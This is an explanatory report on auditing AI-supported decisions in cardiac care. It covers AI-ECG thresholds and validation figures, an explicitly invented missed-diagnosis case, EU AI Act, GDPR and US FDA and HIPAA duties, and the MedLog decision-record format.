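# Auditing AI-supported decisions in cardiac care: logs, reproducibility and the power to challenge

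## What an audit of a cardiac AI decision must establish

Clinicians now use machine-learning software in many decisions about whom to test, refer or treat for heart problems. The software analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), images of the heart and patient records. When a patient comes to harm afterwards, or a clinician doubts a result, someone has to work out what happened. In an audit, someone uses records to establish what the system received, what it produced, who saw the output and what people then did.

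The records an audit needs are often inadequate. Computers of all makes record critical events in a common kind of log called syslog. Medicine has no equivalent standard for recording which clinicians use AI models, or how, when and for whom they use them, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which proposes one called MedLog.

### Four kinds of system

An AI-ECG is a machine-learning model that infers a condition, such as a weak heart muscle, from an electrocardiogram. It usually looks for a low ejection fraction, which means the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. An ECG is cheaper and far more common, so it is an appealing way to pick out the people who need the scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared one such model,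 Tempus ECG-Low EF, for patients aged 40 and over at risk of heart failure. The model uses a 12-lead resting ECG and the patient's age and sex to produce one of three results: low ejection fraction detected, not detected, or unclassifiable. Other products vary the input or the target. EchoNext, which FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists as cleared on 8 June 2026, looks for structural heart disease more broadly. Since December 2025, Wayne General Hospital in Mississippi has used a stethoscope from Eko Health that records heart sounds and an ECG together. Patients qualify for it if they have certain symptoms, including shortness of breath, according to TechTarget's *How a rural community hospital deploys AI to detect heart disease*.

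Cardiac imaging software produces measurements from echocardiograms, CT or MRI scans. It can trace the heart's chambers and calculate the ejection fraction, or quantify the plaque in the coronary arteries (Desroche, Trimaille and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*). *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cardiovascular medicine* (Sharma, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) lists EchoGo Core for echocardiograms, HeartFlow for estimating blood flow from CT, and Cleerly for plaque. Some newer products go beyond measurement and flag a disease. *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (Hodson, 2026) covers one of them, EchoGo Heart Failure.

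Deterioration alarms monitor a stream of data, typically vital signs and laboratory results, and warn that a patient is getting worse. Because the data keep changing, an auditor has to establish exactly which values the model had when the alarm went off. One of the four deployments in *A global log for medical AI* was an alarm of this kind in intensive care, and its logs showed more laboratory testing after alerts.

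Language-model advisers take text as input and produce text as output. Desroche and colleagues describe systems that extract symptoms and risk factors from clinical notes and suggest tests or therapies. The closest widely used product is OpenEvidence, a decision-support platform that synthesises medical literature and helps with documentation. Nearly two-thirds of US physicians use it, and they are due to get EchoNext through it too, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors*. Free-text advice is harder to audit than a number because the exact wording matters and generative models can hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements.

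### From score to finding

An AI-ECG is the easiest of these to follow step by step. The Tempus software first checks the format and quality of the recording. Its model then turns the recording into a continuous score, and the software reports "detected" if the score is at or above a set threshold and "not detected" if it is below. The clinician receives this finding without the score, so they can't tell from the result whether a "not detected" patient scored just below the threshold or far below it.

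The FDA summary calls this score "uncalibrated". *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) defines calibration as the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequency of real events. An uncalibrated score of 0.47 therefore shows only where the patient falls on the model's own scale, and does not mean that 47 in every 100 patients with that score have the condition.

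Someone chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more patients with the condition but also raises more false alarms. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared a range of thresholds for a hospital trial in Taiwan and picked one that kept false alarms at a clinically acceptable level. At that threshold, the model caught 72.4% of patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or less (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.1% of the others (specificity).

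The Tempus model is also locked, so its parameters do not change in use until the manufacturer releases a new version. This makes an audit feasible, because the same recording should give the same score next year. But manufacturers do release new versions. In 2025, the FDA cleared version 2.4.0 of Anumana's low-ejection-fraction algorithm, the successor to 2.3.0, together with a plan that lets the company make specified updates without a new application (FDA, 2025). The threshold can also change while the model stays the same, and Ngwu counts revising it among the normal corrections after deployment.

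### An invented case

The following patient is invented, and so is the software, whose version number has nothing to do with Anumana's.

On 3 March 2026 a breathless woman of 58 has an ECG. At 09:14 AI-ECG version 2.3 scores her 0.47 for low ejection fraction, against a threshold of 0.50, and reports "negative". Her clinician puts off the echocardiogram. On 19 May the hospital admits her with heart failure and an ejection fraction of 30%.

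Nobody measured her ejection fraction in March, so the software may have missed a weak heart muscle, or the muscle may have weakened after that.

### Why advice that nobody has to follow still matters

Trials suggest that AI advice changes care even when clinicians are free to ignore it. A manufacturer could fairly point out that the clinician in the case had that freedom and could have ordered the scan anyway. Tsai and colleagues randomised 13,631 hospital patients under the care of non-cardiologists, and showed doctors an on-screen alert for high-risk results in one arm only. Doctors could ignore the alert. Within 30 days, they had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert arm and 1.1% of the control arm, although similar shares of patients had an echocardiogram (17.1% and 17.3%). Among high-risk patients who had the scan, it confirmed the condition in 34.2% with the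 alert and 20.2% without. The alert seems to have changed who got the scan, partly through more referrals to cardiologists, though the referral analysis was post hoc. Mortality did not differ. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, also finds more diagnoses without substantially more scans.

The evidence above concerns positive results. There is less evidence on how negative results affect care, because the trials mostly did not notify clinicians of them. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reports that in the large primary-care trial, clinicians received alerts only after positive results, followed by weekly email reminders if they did not act. Tsai and colleagues found no clear effect in their low-risk group, but the confidence interval was too wide to exclude one.

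Yet *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI-ECG to give low-risk breathless emergency patients a lower priority for echocardiography, while warning against using it alone to rule out systolic dysfunction. In the emergency study behind this proposal, the model missed about a quarter of the patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less (sensitivity 74%). The FDA documents similarly warn that a Tempus result does not rule out a low ejection fraction, and that a negative result from Anumana's algorithm should not stop further tests in a patient at high risk. A busy clinician who sees "negative" on the screen may still forget these warnings. LITFL's *Trustworthy AI in Cardiology*, a guide for clinicians, lists false reassurance and automation bias, the habit of deferring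 to a machine's output, among the risks.

Clinicians can be falsely reassured without any software, and an audit that looked only for software errors would miss such cases. In February 2025, a NewYork-Presbyterian emergency department sent a breathless patient home with a diagnosis of asthma after normal laboratory tests. EchoNext later flagged the ECG from that visit, an echocardiogram showed a weakened heart, and the patient eventually had a transplant, as TechTarget reports.

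### One decision or the whole system

People often answer a question about one patient with a figure about thousands, but a system can miss a patient and still perform exactly as its manufacturer promised. In the validation study published by the FDA (2023), Anumana's algorithm had a negative predictive value of 98.4%, meaning that 98.4% of patients with a negative result had an ejection fraction above 40%. Only 7.9% of the patients in the study had an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, so a test that called everybody negative would have had a negative predictive value of 92.1%. The algorithm's sensitivity was 84.5%, so about 170 of the 1,096 affected patients received a negative result.

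Even with good overall performance figures, the software may have received another patient's ECG or run an outdated version in a particular case. The figures also depend on which recordings are counted. Anumana's quality checks rejected 2,040 of the 16,000 recordings, and Bollmann and colleagues report a sensitivity of 76.5% in an intention-to-diagnose analysis, which includes such recordings.

Auditing a system's performance means collecting many cases with known outcomes and checking whether the threshold is sensible, whether some groups of patients fare worse and whether accuracy is slipping. An audit of one decision reconstructs a single case completely. The invented patient shows how much the two can differ. The Tempus and Anumana validation studies both included only echocardiograms done within 30 days of the ECG. Hers came after 77 days, so she would not count as a miss under their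 rules, even though she still deserves an explanation.

Records of single decisions contribute to the wider audit once there are enough of them. In one MedLog deployment, the pooled logs showed that a model predicting whether patients would turn up for appointments performed worse during severe weather, a pattern no single entry could have revealed.

### The questions for one decision

Auditing one decision requires answering seven questions. Jurisdictions differ in which of the answers a manufacturer or hospital must keep by law.

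1. What went into the model? The auditor needs the recording itself, proof that it belongs to this patient, and any other inputs such as age and sex. The recording must also be one the product can handle: Tempus, for instance, accepts only certain ECG machines and excludes patients with paced rhythms.

2. Which version ran, and with which threshold? Ngwu argues that the hospital should keep its own record of the deployed version and not rely on the vendor's.

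3. What came out? This covers the score, the finding and the text on the screen. Anumana's algorithm has no display of its own and passes its result to other companies' software, so what the model produced and what the clinician read could differ.

4. Who saw the result, and when? A finding that reached the chart after the patient had gone home played no part in the decision to send her there.

5. What else was known at the time? The information state is everything available to the model, and separately to the clinician, at the moment of the decision, and nothing that arrived later. The invented clinician knew that the woman was breathless; an AI-ECG working from the waveform, age and sex would not. Neither had the ejection fraction of 30%, and an auditor who lets that figure colour the judgement of 3 March is judging with hindsight.

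6. Can the output be reproduced? The test is a replay: running the stored input again through the stored model version and comparing the result with the logged output.

7. Did anyone object, and did they get an answer? An objection may take the form of an override, a clinician's decision to act against the system's recommendation. Ngwu wants high-risk disagreements of this sort to be visible for review, with the clinician's authority intact.

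### Why the answers depend on one another

Most of these answers come from the decision record, which stores the details of one use of a model on one patient, including the inputs, model version, output, recipient and what followed. The record alone proves little about the model, because an entry of 0.47 shows just that some part of the system wrote down that number. Only a replay can show whether version 2.3 gives that score for this woman's ECG or whether something went wrong between the model and the log.

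Reproducibility is the degree to which a replay gives the same result. It depends on logging, because a replay needs the original recording and the exact model version. It also depends on access to the model, which outsiders rarely have. Bollmann and colleagues cite a comparison study in which only 4 of 51 published AI-ECG models for a weak heart muscle could be independently tested. A hospital that wants to replay a decision probably has to secure the right to access the model when it buys the product.

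Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person, here mainly a clinician, to challenge an output or the system's behaviour and get a reasoned response. A reasoned response requires a record and a replay of the decision. Without them, if the woman's clinician complained in May, the manufacturer could reply only that the system's negative results are correct 98% of the time. That figure is true of the population but doesn't show whether her result was correct.

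The record is also of use only if someone can question the decision, which is easier to overlook. Negative results tend to trigger no alert or reminder, so even a perfect record of 3 March could sit unopened for years. Someone has to connect the admission in May with the ECG in March and ask about it, and that person needs somewhere to send the question.

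## Finding out which legal duties apply

How much a hospital must record about an AI result, and to whom it must explain that result, depends on how the law classifies the software. The following questions sort most cardiac products:

1. In the EU, is the software a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale? If so, it is high-risk under the AI Act, and duties on logging and oversight follow.
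2. Does its use also appear in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses? The answer affects the patient's right to an explanation and possibly the date on which the duties start.
3. In the US, does it meet all four conditions that exempt decision support from device regulation?

Data protection and health privacy law (GDPR in the EU, HIPAA in the US) comes on top, whatever the answers.

In both jurisdictions, what the maker intends the software to do helps determine which legal duties apply. An auditor should therefore start by collecting the versions of the instructions for use and marketing material that were current on the day of the decision.

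### When cardiac software is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which places an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invented case, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The *Article 6* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act gives two routes to high-risk status. The first applies if the AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the safety laws in Annex I, and only if that law requires a third party to assess the product. The second covers the uses in Annex III.

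The product route applies to most cardiac software. Annex I lists the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), whose Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. These classes require a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to assess products. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices are high-risk for this reason.

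Lawyers disagree about software in class I, the lowest class, where manufacturers mostly certify their own devices. Taylor Wessing thinks some of this software may not count as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that self-certification does not exempt it. That argument relies on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which treat a manufacturer's own checks as equivalent to outside assessment only where the product law makes harmonised standards mandatory for those checks. Osborne Clarke itself notes that the MDR has no such condition, so Taylor Wessing's reading looks more convincing. The disagreement affects few cardiac products, because software that informs diagnosis rarely belongs in class I.

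When AI is a feature of a larger machine, another check is whether it counts as a safety component. Since the 2026 amendment, features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not count, unless their failure would endanger health. The Commission's draft includes false negatives among possible failures. If AI in an ultrasound scanner speeds up the examination but can cause a clinician to miss a weak heart, its time-saving purpose won't exempt it.

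### What the provider and the hospital must do

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include explaining an individual result to a clinician.

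The article lists minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the result. The article has no such list for an AI-ECG and doesn't mention the recording, score, threshold, model version or recipient.

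The wording of Article 12 does not settle whether a log of errors, restarts and updates is enough. A manufacturer could argue that such a log serves all three purposes. An auditor would have the better argument that it falls short, because the article also requires traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and nobody can trace a diagnostic finding without knowing its input and the version of the system that produced it. Technical standards may eventually specify which fields to log, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on this part of the Act. A hospital buying software before then should specify the fields in its contract.

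**Article 14**, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The clinician in the invented case saw only "negative". One could argue that a display without the score prevents correct interpretation, although Article 14 does not expressly require one. It also does not require anyone to record an override or the reason for it.

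Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For the ECG of 3 March 2026, the six-month minimum would end on 3 September, after the admission on 19 May but before any complaint made in October.

Each party has this duty only for logs under its control. If the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may hold no logs. If a third company's software displays the result, as with Anumana's algorithm, that company may hold the record of what the clinician saw, even though it is neither the algorithm's provider nor its deployer. A hospital should find out who holds each log before it signs a contract.

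Article 26 gives the hospital other duties too:

- It must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
- It must monitor the system's operation and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that use according to the instructions may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority and suspend use. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules.

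A hospital that never looks at its logs will struggle to show that it monitored the AI system. The duty to monitor may matter more to an auditor than the six-month retention rule, because someone at the hospital has to notice a run of missed patients while the logs still exist.

### When the duties start

None of these four articles applied to the invented hospital on 3 March 2026. They will apply later than the legislators first planned, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The EU published this amendment on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The dates are now as follows:

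- For AI in medical devices and other Annex I products, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before.
- For the uses in Annex III, they start on 2 December 2027.
- A system already on the market before its date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. What counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a hospital can buy another unit later and still benefit.
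- Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Under the exemption for older systems, a private hospital could still be running version 2.3 in 2035 with no duty under the AI Act to keep its logs, if the manufacturer never significantly changes the design. A manufacturer that improves its model may become subject to all the duties. Public hospitals can't count on the exemption. The 2030 deadline applies to public authorities, but the Act doesn't define "public authority", so these hospitals will need legal advice on whether the deadline covers them.

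### One set of rules or two

Industry associations, including MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed, wanted AI medical devices to follow device law alone. Manufacturers already need a quality system, technical documentation and, usually, a notified body's certificate under the MDR, and the AI Act adds requirements on many of the same subjects. Parts of this complaint appear in the amendment's recitals, which refer to the need to avoid duplicated assessment, testing, documentation and reporting, and acknowledge that late standards and slow national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected.

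The argument for keeping both regimes is that they address different risks. According to the recitals, the AI Act complements device law by dealing with bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, third-party attacks and lack of transparency. Manufacturers can add the AI checks to their existing risk and quality systems instead of building new ones.

Parliament had proposed moving all the product laws, including the MDR, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, but the final amendment moved only machinery, so the exemption for medical devices failed. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products. Article 26, which requires hospitals to keep logs and monitor the system, is not one of them. The Commission must write the Act's logging requirements into machinery law, including the provider's duty to keep logs, but Article 26 is not included in that instruction.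 Reducing paperwork for manufacturers is a reasonable aim, but moving medical devices in the same way would also have removed hospitals' duties under the AI Act, and device law is mainly about manufacturers.

In a smaller concession to industry, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where it will limit duties that device law already covers. It may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not Article 26. It may do so only where device law gives equal or better protection, and Parliament or the Council can object. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs that the system generates, so the hospital's duty could still shrink if limits on Article 12 lead to less logging.

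The argument continues over the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR itself. Taylor Wessing reports that the proposal would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. The proposal was still a draft in June 2026, when Osborne Clarke noted that it might also change how the MDR classifies software. That could remove some products from notified-body review and therefore from high-risk status. Until legislators adopt a revision, manufacturers and hospitals should prepare for both regimes.

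### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. BEUC, the consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

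The right applies only if three conditions are met. The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be a high-risk system "listed in Annex III".

The last condition seems to exclude cardiac patients. Medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, and Annex III has no general entry for diagnosis or treatment. On this reading, a patient whose heart failure an algorithm missed cannot demand an explanation, although someone whom a bank turns down because of a credit score can do so.

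A system can fall under both Annex I and Annex III of the EU AI Act, and Annex III includes biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft guidelines count ECGs as biometric data and health as a sensitive attribute. One of the draft's examples is a system that infers disease stage from a patient's gait. An AI-ECG that sorts patients into "low ejection fraction detected" and "not detected" does something very similar.

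Taken literally, the Act's definitions support this reading. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, this one does not require the data to identify anyone. A biometric categorisation system uses such data to assign people to categories. The Act makes an exception for categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service, but in an AI-ECG the categorisation is the whole service.

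The objection is that this reading is too broad. If inferring an illness from any bodily signal counts as biometric categorisation, a large share of diagnostic devices belong in Annex III, and the later date that legislators chose for medical devices would make little difference to them. The draft is also not binding, and the consultation on it ran until 23 July 2026. A court might well prefer a narrower reading.

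So the answer differs between products:

- **AI-ECG and other signal-based tools** may fall within Annex III if the Commission keeps its draft position.
- **Imaging software** is less certain. A heart scan also records a physical characteristic, but the examples that Osborne Clarke reports are signals and behaviour, such as ECG, heartbeats and gait.
- **Emergency triage tools** are in Annex III under a separate entry, even if they are also medical devices. An AI-ECG could come under this entry if its manufacturer adopted the emergency use that Bollmann and colleagues propose.
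- **Software that works from notes and laboratory values** is usually outside, unless its makers intend it for triage or another listed use.

Annex III therefore leaves out many cardiac devices, but it is unsafe to assume, as many do, that it leaves out all of them. Whether a device falls under Annex III affects much more than whether Article 86 applies. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must also tell them so. If an AI-ECG falls under Annex III, the earlier date of 2 December 2027 would presumably apply too, and a manufacturer preparing for August 2028 would be eight months late.

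Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones the sections that classify high-risk systems and set out most of the duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The right seems unworkable until the classification rules apply, so December 2027 is the more plausible practical start.

A patient who meets every condition in Article 86 is entitled to a limited answer, but not to the score, a replay or a second opinion. The article gives her clinician no rights.

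### What the GDPR adds

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In practice this means checking the General Data Protection Regulation first, as an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc explains.

The simplest GDPR right is in Article 15, which entitles a patient to a copy of her personal data whether or not a decision was automated. The copy should include the ECG and any stored output about her. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that patients can have a first copy of their medical records free, even if they want it to bring a claim. But the right covers only data that exist, so if the software sent "negative" to the hospital and discarded the 0.47 score, the patient will receive only "negative".

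Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the outcome, and extra limits apply to the use of health data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to these decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling (2023) weakens a hospital's defence that a decision was not solely automated because a clinician made it. In that case, a German credit agency calculated scores and lenders decided on the loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an AI-ECG result could itself be an automated decision if clinicians nearly always follow it.

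The analogy is limited because a lender may have little besides the score, while the clinician in the invented case had examined a breathless woman and could order a scan whatever the result. Much would depend on how clinicians use the results. A hospital can point to real human judgement if its clinicians override one negative result in five, but the patient's argument is much stronger if they override one in a thousand, or if a negative result automatically moves patients down a waiting list. A hospital that doesn't record overrides can't show how often they happen.

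*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) clarified what the explanation must contain. A telephone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. Telling her how changes in her data would have affected the result might be sufficient. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

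Telling someone what change would have altered a decision works well when the decision depends on income or missed payments. It is harder for an ECG model that uses a whole waveform, because there may be no simple change to the recording that would raise a score from 0.47 to 0.50 and mean anything to a patient. A hospital could at least tell the patient her score, the threshold and how often the model misses people with her condition.

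### The US test for decision support

US law asks whether software is a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, a software function must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from devices that test samples such as blood, or any signal or pattern that a signal acquisition system, such as an ECG machine, has recorded.
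2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

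An AI-ECG fails the first criterion because it derives a diagnosis from the tracing, which is a pattern in the signal that electrodes pick up. The software therefore remains a device, however clear its explanations are and however freely the clinician can ignore it. By contrast, a program that uses a heart rate written in the patient's chart is working with medical information. A deterioration alarm that follows a stream of vital signs is likely to fail for the same reason as the AI-ECG.

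The FDA's January 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2022 version, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the fourth, it recommends telling the professional what the software is for, which patients and inputs it suits, how its logic works (in plain language), which data and studies support it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. An auditor wants to know much the same things, but the guidance does not require anyone to store what the professional saw.

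The FDA also does not extend the exemption to software for time-critical decisions, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its advice and will probably follow it. The same drug advice could therefore be exempt in a routine clinic but regulated in a resuscitation room.

The FDA's 2022 guidance expected software to give a list of options. The 2026 version says the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This changes enforcement policy rather than the statute, so later FDA leadership could reverse it.

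When software is regulated as a medical device, an auditor has a defined version, a manufacturer with legal responsibilities and a public summary like those for Tempus and Anumana. But no general US rule requires the software to log each result automatically and the hospital to keep those logs, as Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act do. Software exempt from device regulation may leave even fewer records.

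### HIPAA and certified health records

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals and their contractors to have audit controls that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information. These controls are meant for security purposes, such as catching an employee who reads a neighbour's chart, and the rule doesn't specify which clinical data they must record.

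These access logs can help show who opened a result and when. For the invented patient, they might show that the clinician opened the ECG report at 09:20, or that nobody opened it until the following day. They do not have to include the score, threshold or model version, and they do not show whether the person who opened the report noticed the finding.

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified health record software to give users access to information about the predictive tools they supply, including intended use, inputs, known risks and validation. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing this "model card" requirement in a deregulatory package, HTI-5. The requirement stands until a final rule removes it. A hospital that relies on the information should check the status of the proposal and ask for the same details in its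 contract. The cards describe a model in general and do not cover its result for an individual patient.

### Three systems classified

In the EU, the AI-ECG in the invented case is a medical device that a notified body must assess, so it is high-risk by the product route. The high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028 if the manufacturer first markets it after that date or significantly changes its design. It may also count as biometric categorisation under Annex III, which would bring the earlier start date and the right to an explanation. In the US, it is a device because it analyses a waveform. Both classifications are fairly secure, and the main uncertainty is whether Annex III applies.

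A guideline-based drug adviser reads the ejection fraction, kidney function, potassium and current drugs from the record, applies a published heart failure guideline, and suggests a drug with the relevant passage beside it. In the US it probably meets all four criteria for exclusion from device regulation, unless it is intended for emergencies. In the EU it is probably a medical device, because it gives treatment advice about an individual. Whether it counts as AI is harder to decide. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude those that only execute rules written by people. Yet the amendment's list of AI types includes expert and knowledge-based systems. A fixed table of doses is likely to be outside the Act, while a program that reasons over a large body of medical rules may be inside it. If the adviser is outside the Act, Articles 12 and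 26 do not apply, although device law does.

The classification of a language-model adviser depends most on what its maker claims. A tool that only searches and summarises medical literature may be neither a medical device nor a high-risk system in the EU. If the maker promotes it for choosing a particular patient's treatment, it probably becomes a device that needs assessment by a notified body, and therefore a high-risk system. A hospital may also take on the duties of a provider if it turns a general chatbot into an adviser on which cardiac patients to discharge.

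In the US, a text-only adviser for clinicians can meet the first three criteria, so its regulatory status depends on the fourth. Citations let a clinician check whether a guideline supports the advice, but they do not show why the model chose it for this patient, and the model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. A maker could argue that the clinician needs only the medical basis, not the model's internal workings. That argument is plausible for a short answer with accurate sources, but weak for a long one that combines twenty facts from the chart.

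Products that combine several functions, such as OpenEvidence with EchoNext added, make it harder to tell which duties apply. US law classifies each software function separately, so the ECG function is a device even if the literature search is exempt. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, a whole combined system can become high-risk if one module has a use listed in Annex III, according to Osborne Clarke. A company selling the same bundle in both markets might therefore need full AI Act logging in Europe for a literature search that is exempt in the US.

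## Deciding what to record for each decision

Article 12 of the AI Act does not list the fields to record for an AI-ECG, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) also points out, so manufacturers and hospitals largely decide what a decision record contains. The MedLog protocol, from *A global log for medical AI*, provides such a list and is a good starting point, although cardiac work needs some additions.

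### The nine fields of a MedLog record

A MedLog record covers one run of a model. For an AI-ECG, that means one analysis of one recording. The record has nine fields:

1. The header identifies the run. It holds a unique event identifier, the server, the version of the MedLog format, and the times at which the system fetched the inputs and called the model.
2. The model field gives the model and its version, with links to documents describing the model and its training data. It also covers any changes made to the model at run time.
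3. The user field identifies whoever or whatever called the model. At a minimum this is the software process that made the call, and where possible also the people behind it.
4. The target field identifies the patient.
5. The inputs field holds the data that the model received or, if they are too large to copy, an identifier for retrieving them.
6. The artifacts field is optional and holds by-products of the calculation. Examples are uncertainty estimates, heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced the result, and documents that a language model retrieved.
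7. The outputs field holds whatever the system produced for people to read, including scores, labels, explanations and recommendations.
8. The outcomes field records what clinicians did and what happened to the patient. Often the only link between a result and a later event is their timing, so the record can also state how strong the link is.
9. The feedback field holds users' ratings and comments.

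MedLog's user field may not identify the clinician who reads the result. Hospitals often set up an AI-ECG to run automatically when a new recording arrives, so the field may list the ECG archive as the user. Hospitals can add evidence of the clinician's later activity from the health record's access log under outcomes, but MedLog does not require this.

None of the nine descriptions mentions the threshold, which is needed to explain why a score of 0.47 was reported as "negative". A hospital that adopts MedLog for cardiac software should therefore add the threshold, the exact text on the screen, the name of the person who opened the result and the time they opened it. It should also record a time for each input, and the Bern pilot below shows why.

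### Building the record from messages

MedLog software starts writing the record when a run begins. The first message contains the header, model, user, target and inputs, and it creates the event identifier. Later messages include that identifier and add the artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as they become available. For example, a hospital admission in May can be added to the record of an ECG in March.

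This order matters most when something fails. If the AI-ECG crashes halfway through or rejects a noisy recording, the first message has already arrived, so the auditor finds a record with inputs and no output. If the software wrote a record only after a successful run, the auditor couldn't tell this patient apart from one whose ECG never reached the model.

The method can't detect a run that never starts. If a network fault stops an ECG from reaching the AI server, no part of the system sends a first message. A hospital can find these cases by comparing each day's list of ECGs with that day's records.

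The logging software must also create a record for every run, whatever the result. In MedLog's tetanus pilot, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. A similar rule for an AI-ECG would have left the invented patient's result of 0.47 unrecorded.

A hospital can install MedLog at the gateway through which its systems call the model, without changing the model or asking the vendor for help. But the gateway can record only what passes through it, so if the model returns a finding without its score, a hospital that wants the score has to ask for it in the contract.

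### Two draft standards for AI logs

Standards committees are writing two documents that should help manufacturers comply with Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems generally. EN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and relates its requirements to the AI Act.

Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final-draft stage, and national standards bodies were still commenting on EN 18229-1. The German standards body's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), now gives the international text a 2026 number but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN, the European standards committee, plans to publish the two European versions in mid-2027.

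The status matters because a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such standard under the AI Act covers quality management. Following either logging draft does not yet give a manufacturer that presumption.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a typical log entry as a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. Its examples include a "user override event", so the format can record a clinician's disagreement. Manufacturers choose which events to log according to risk. They must explain their criteria in the technical documentation, justify the accuracy of their timestamps and specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory. An auditor should ask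 for this documentation because it should show whether a missing entry reflects a fault or a deliberate choice.

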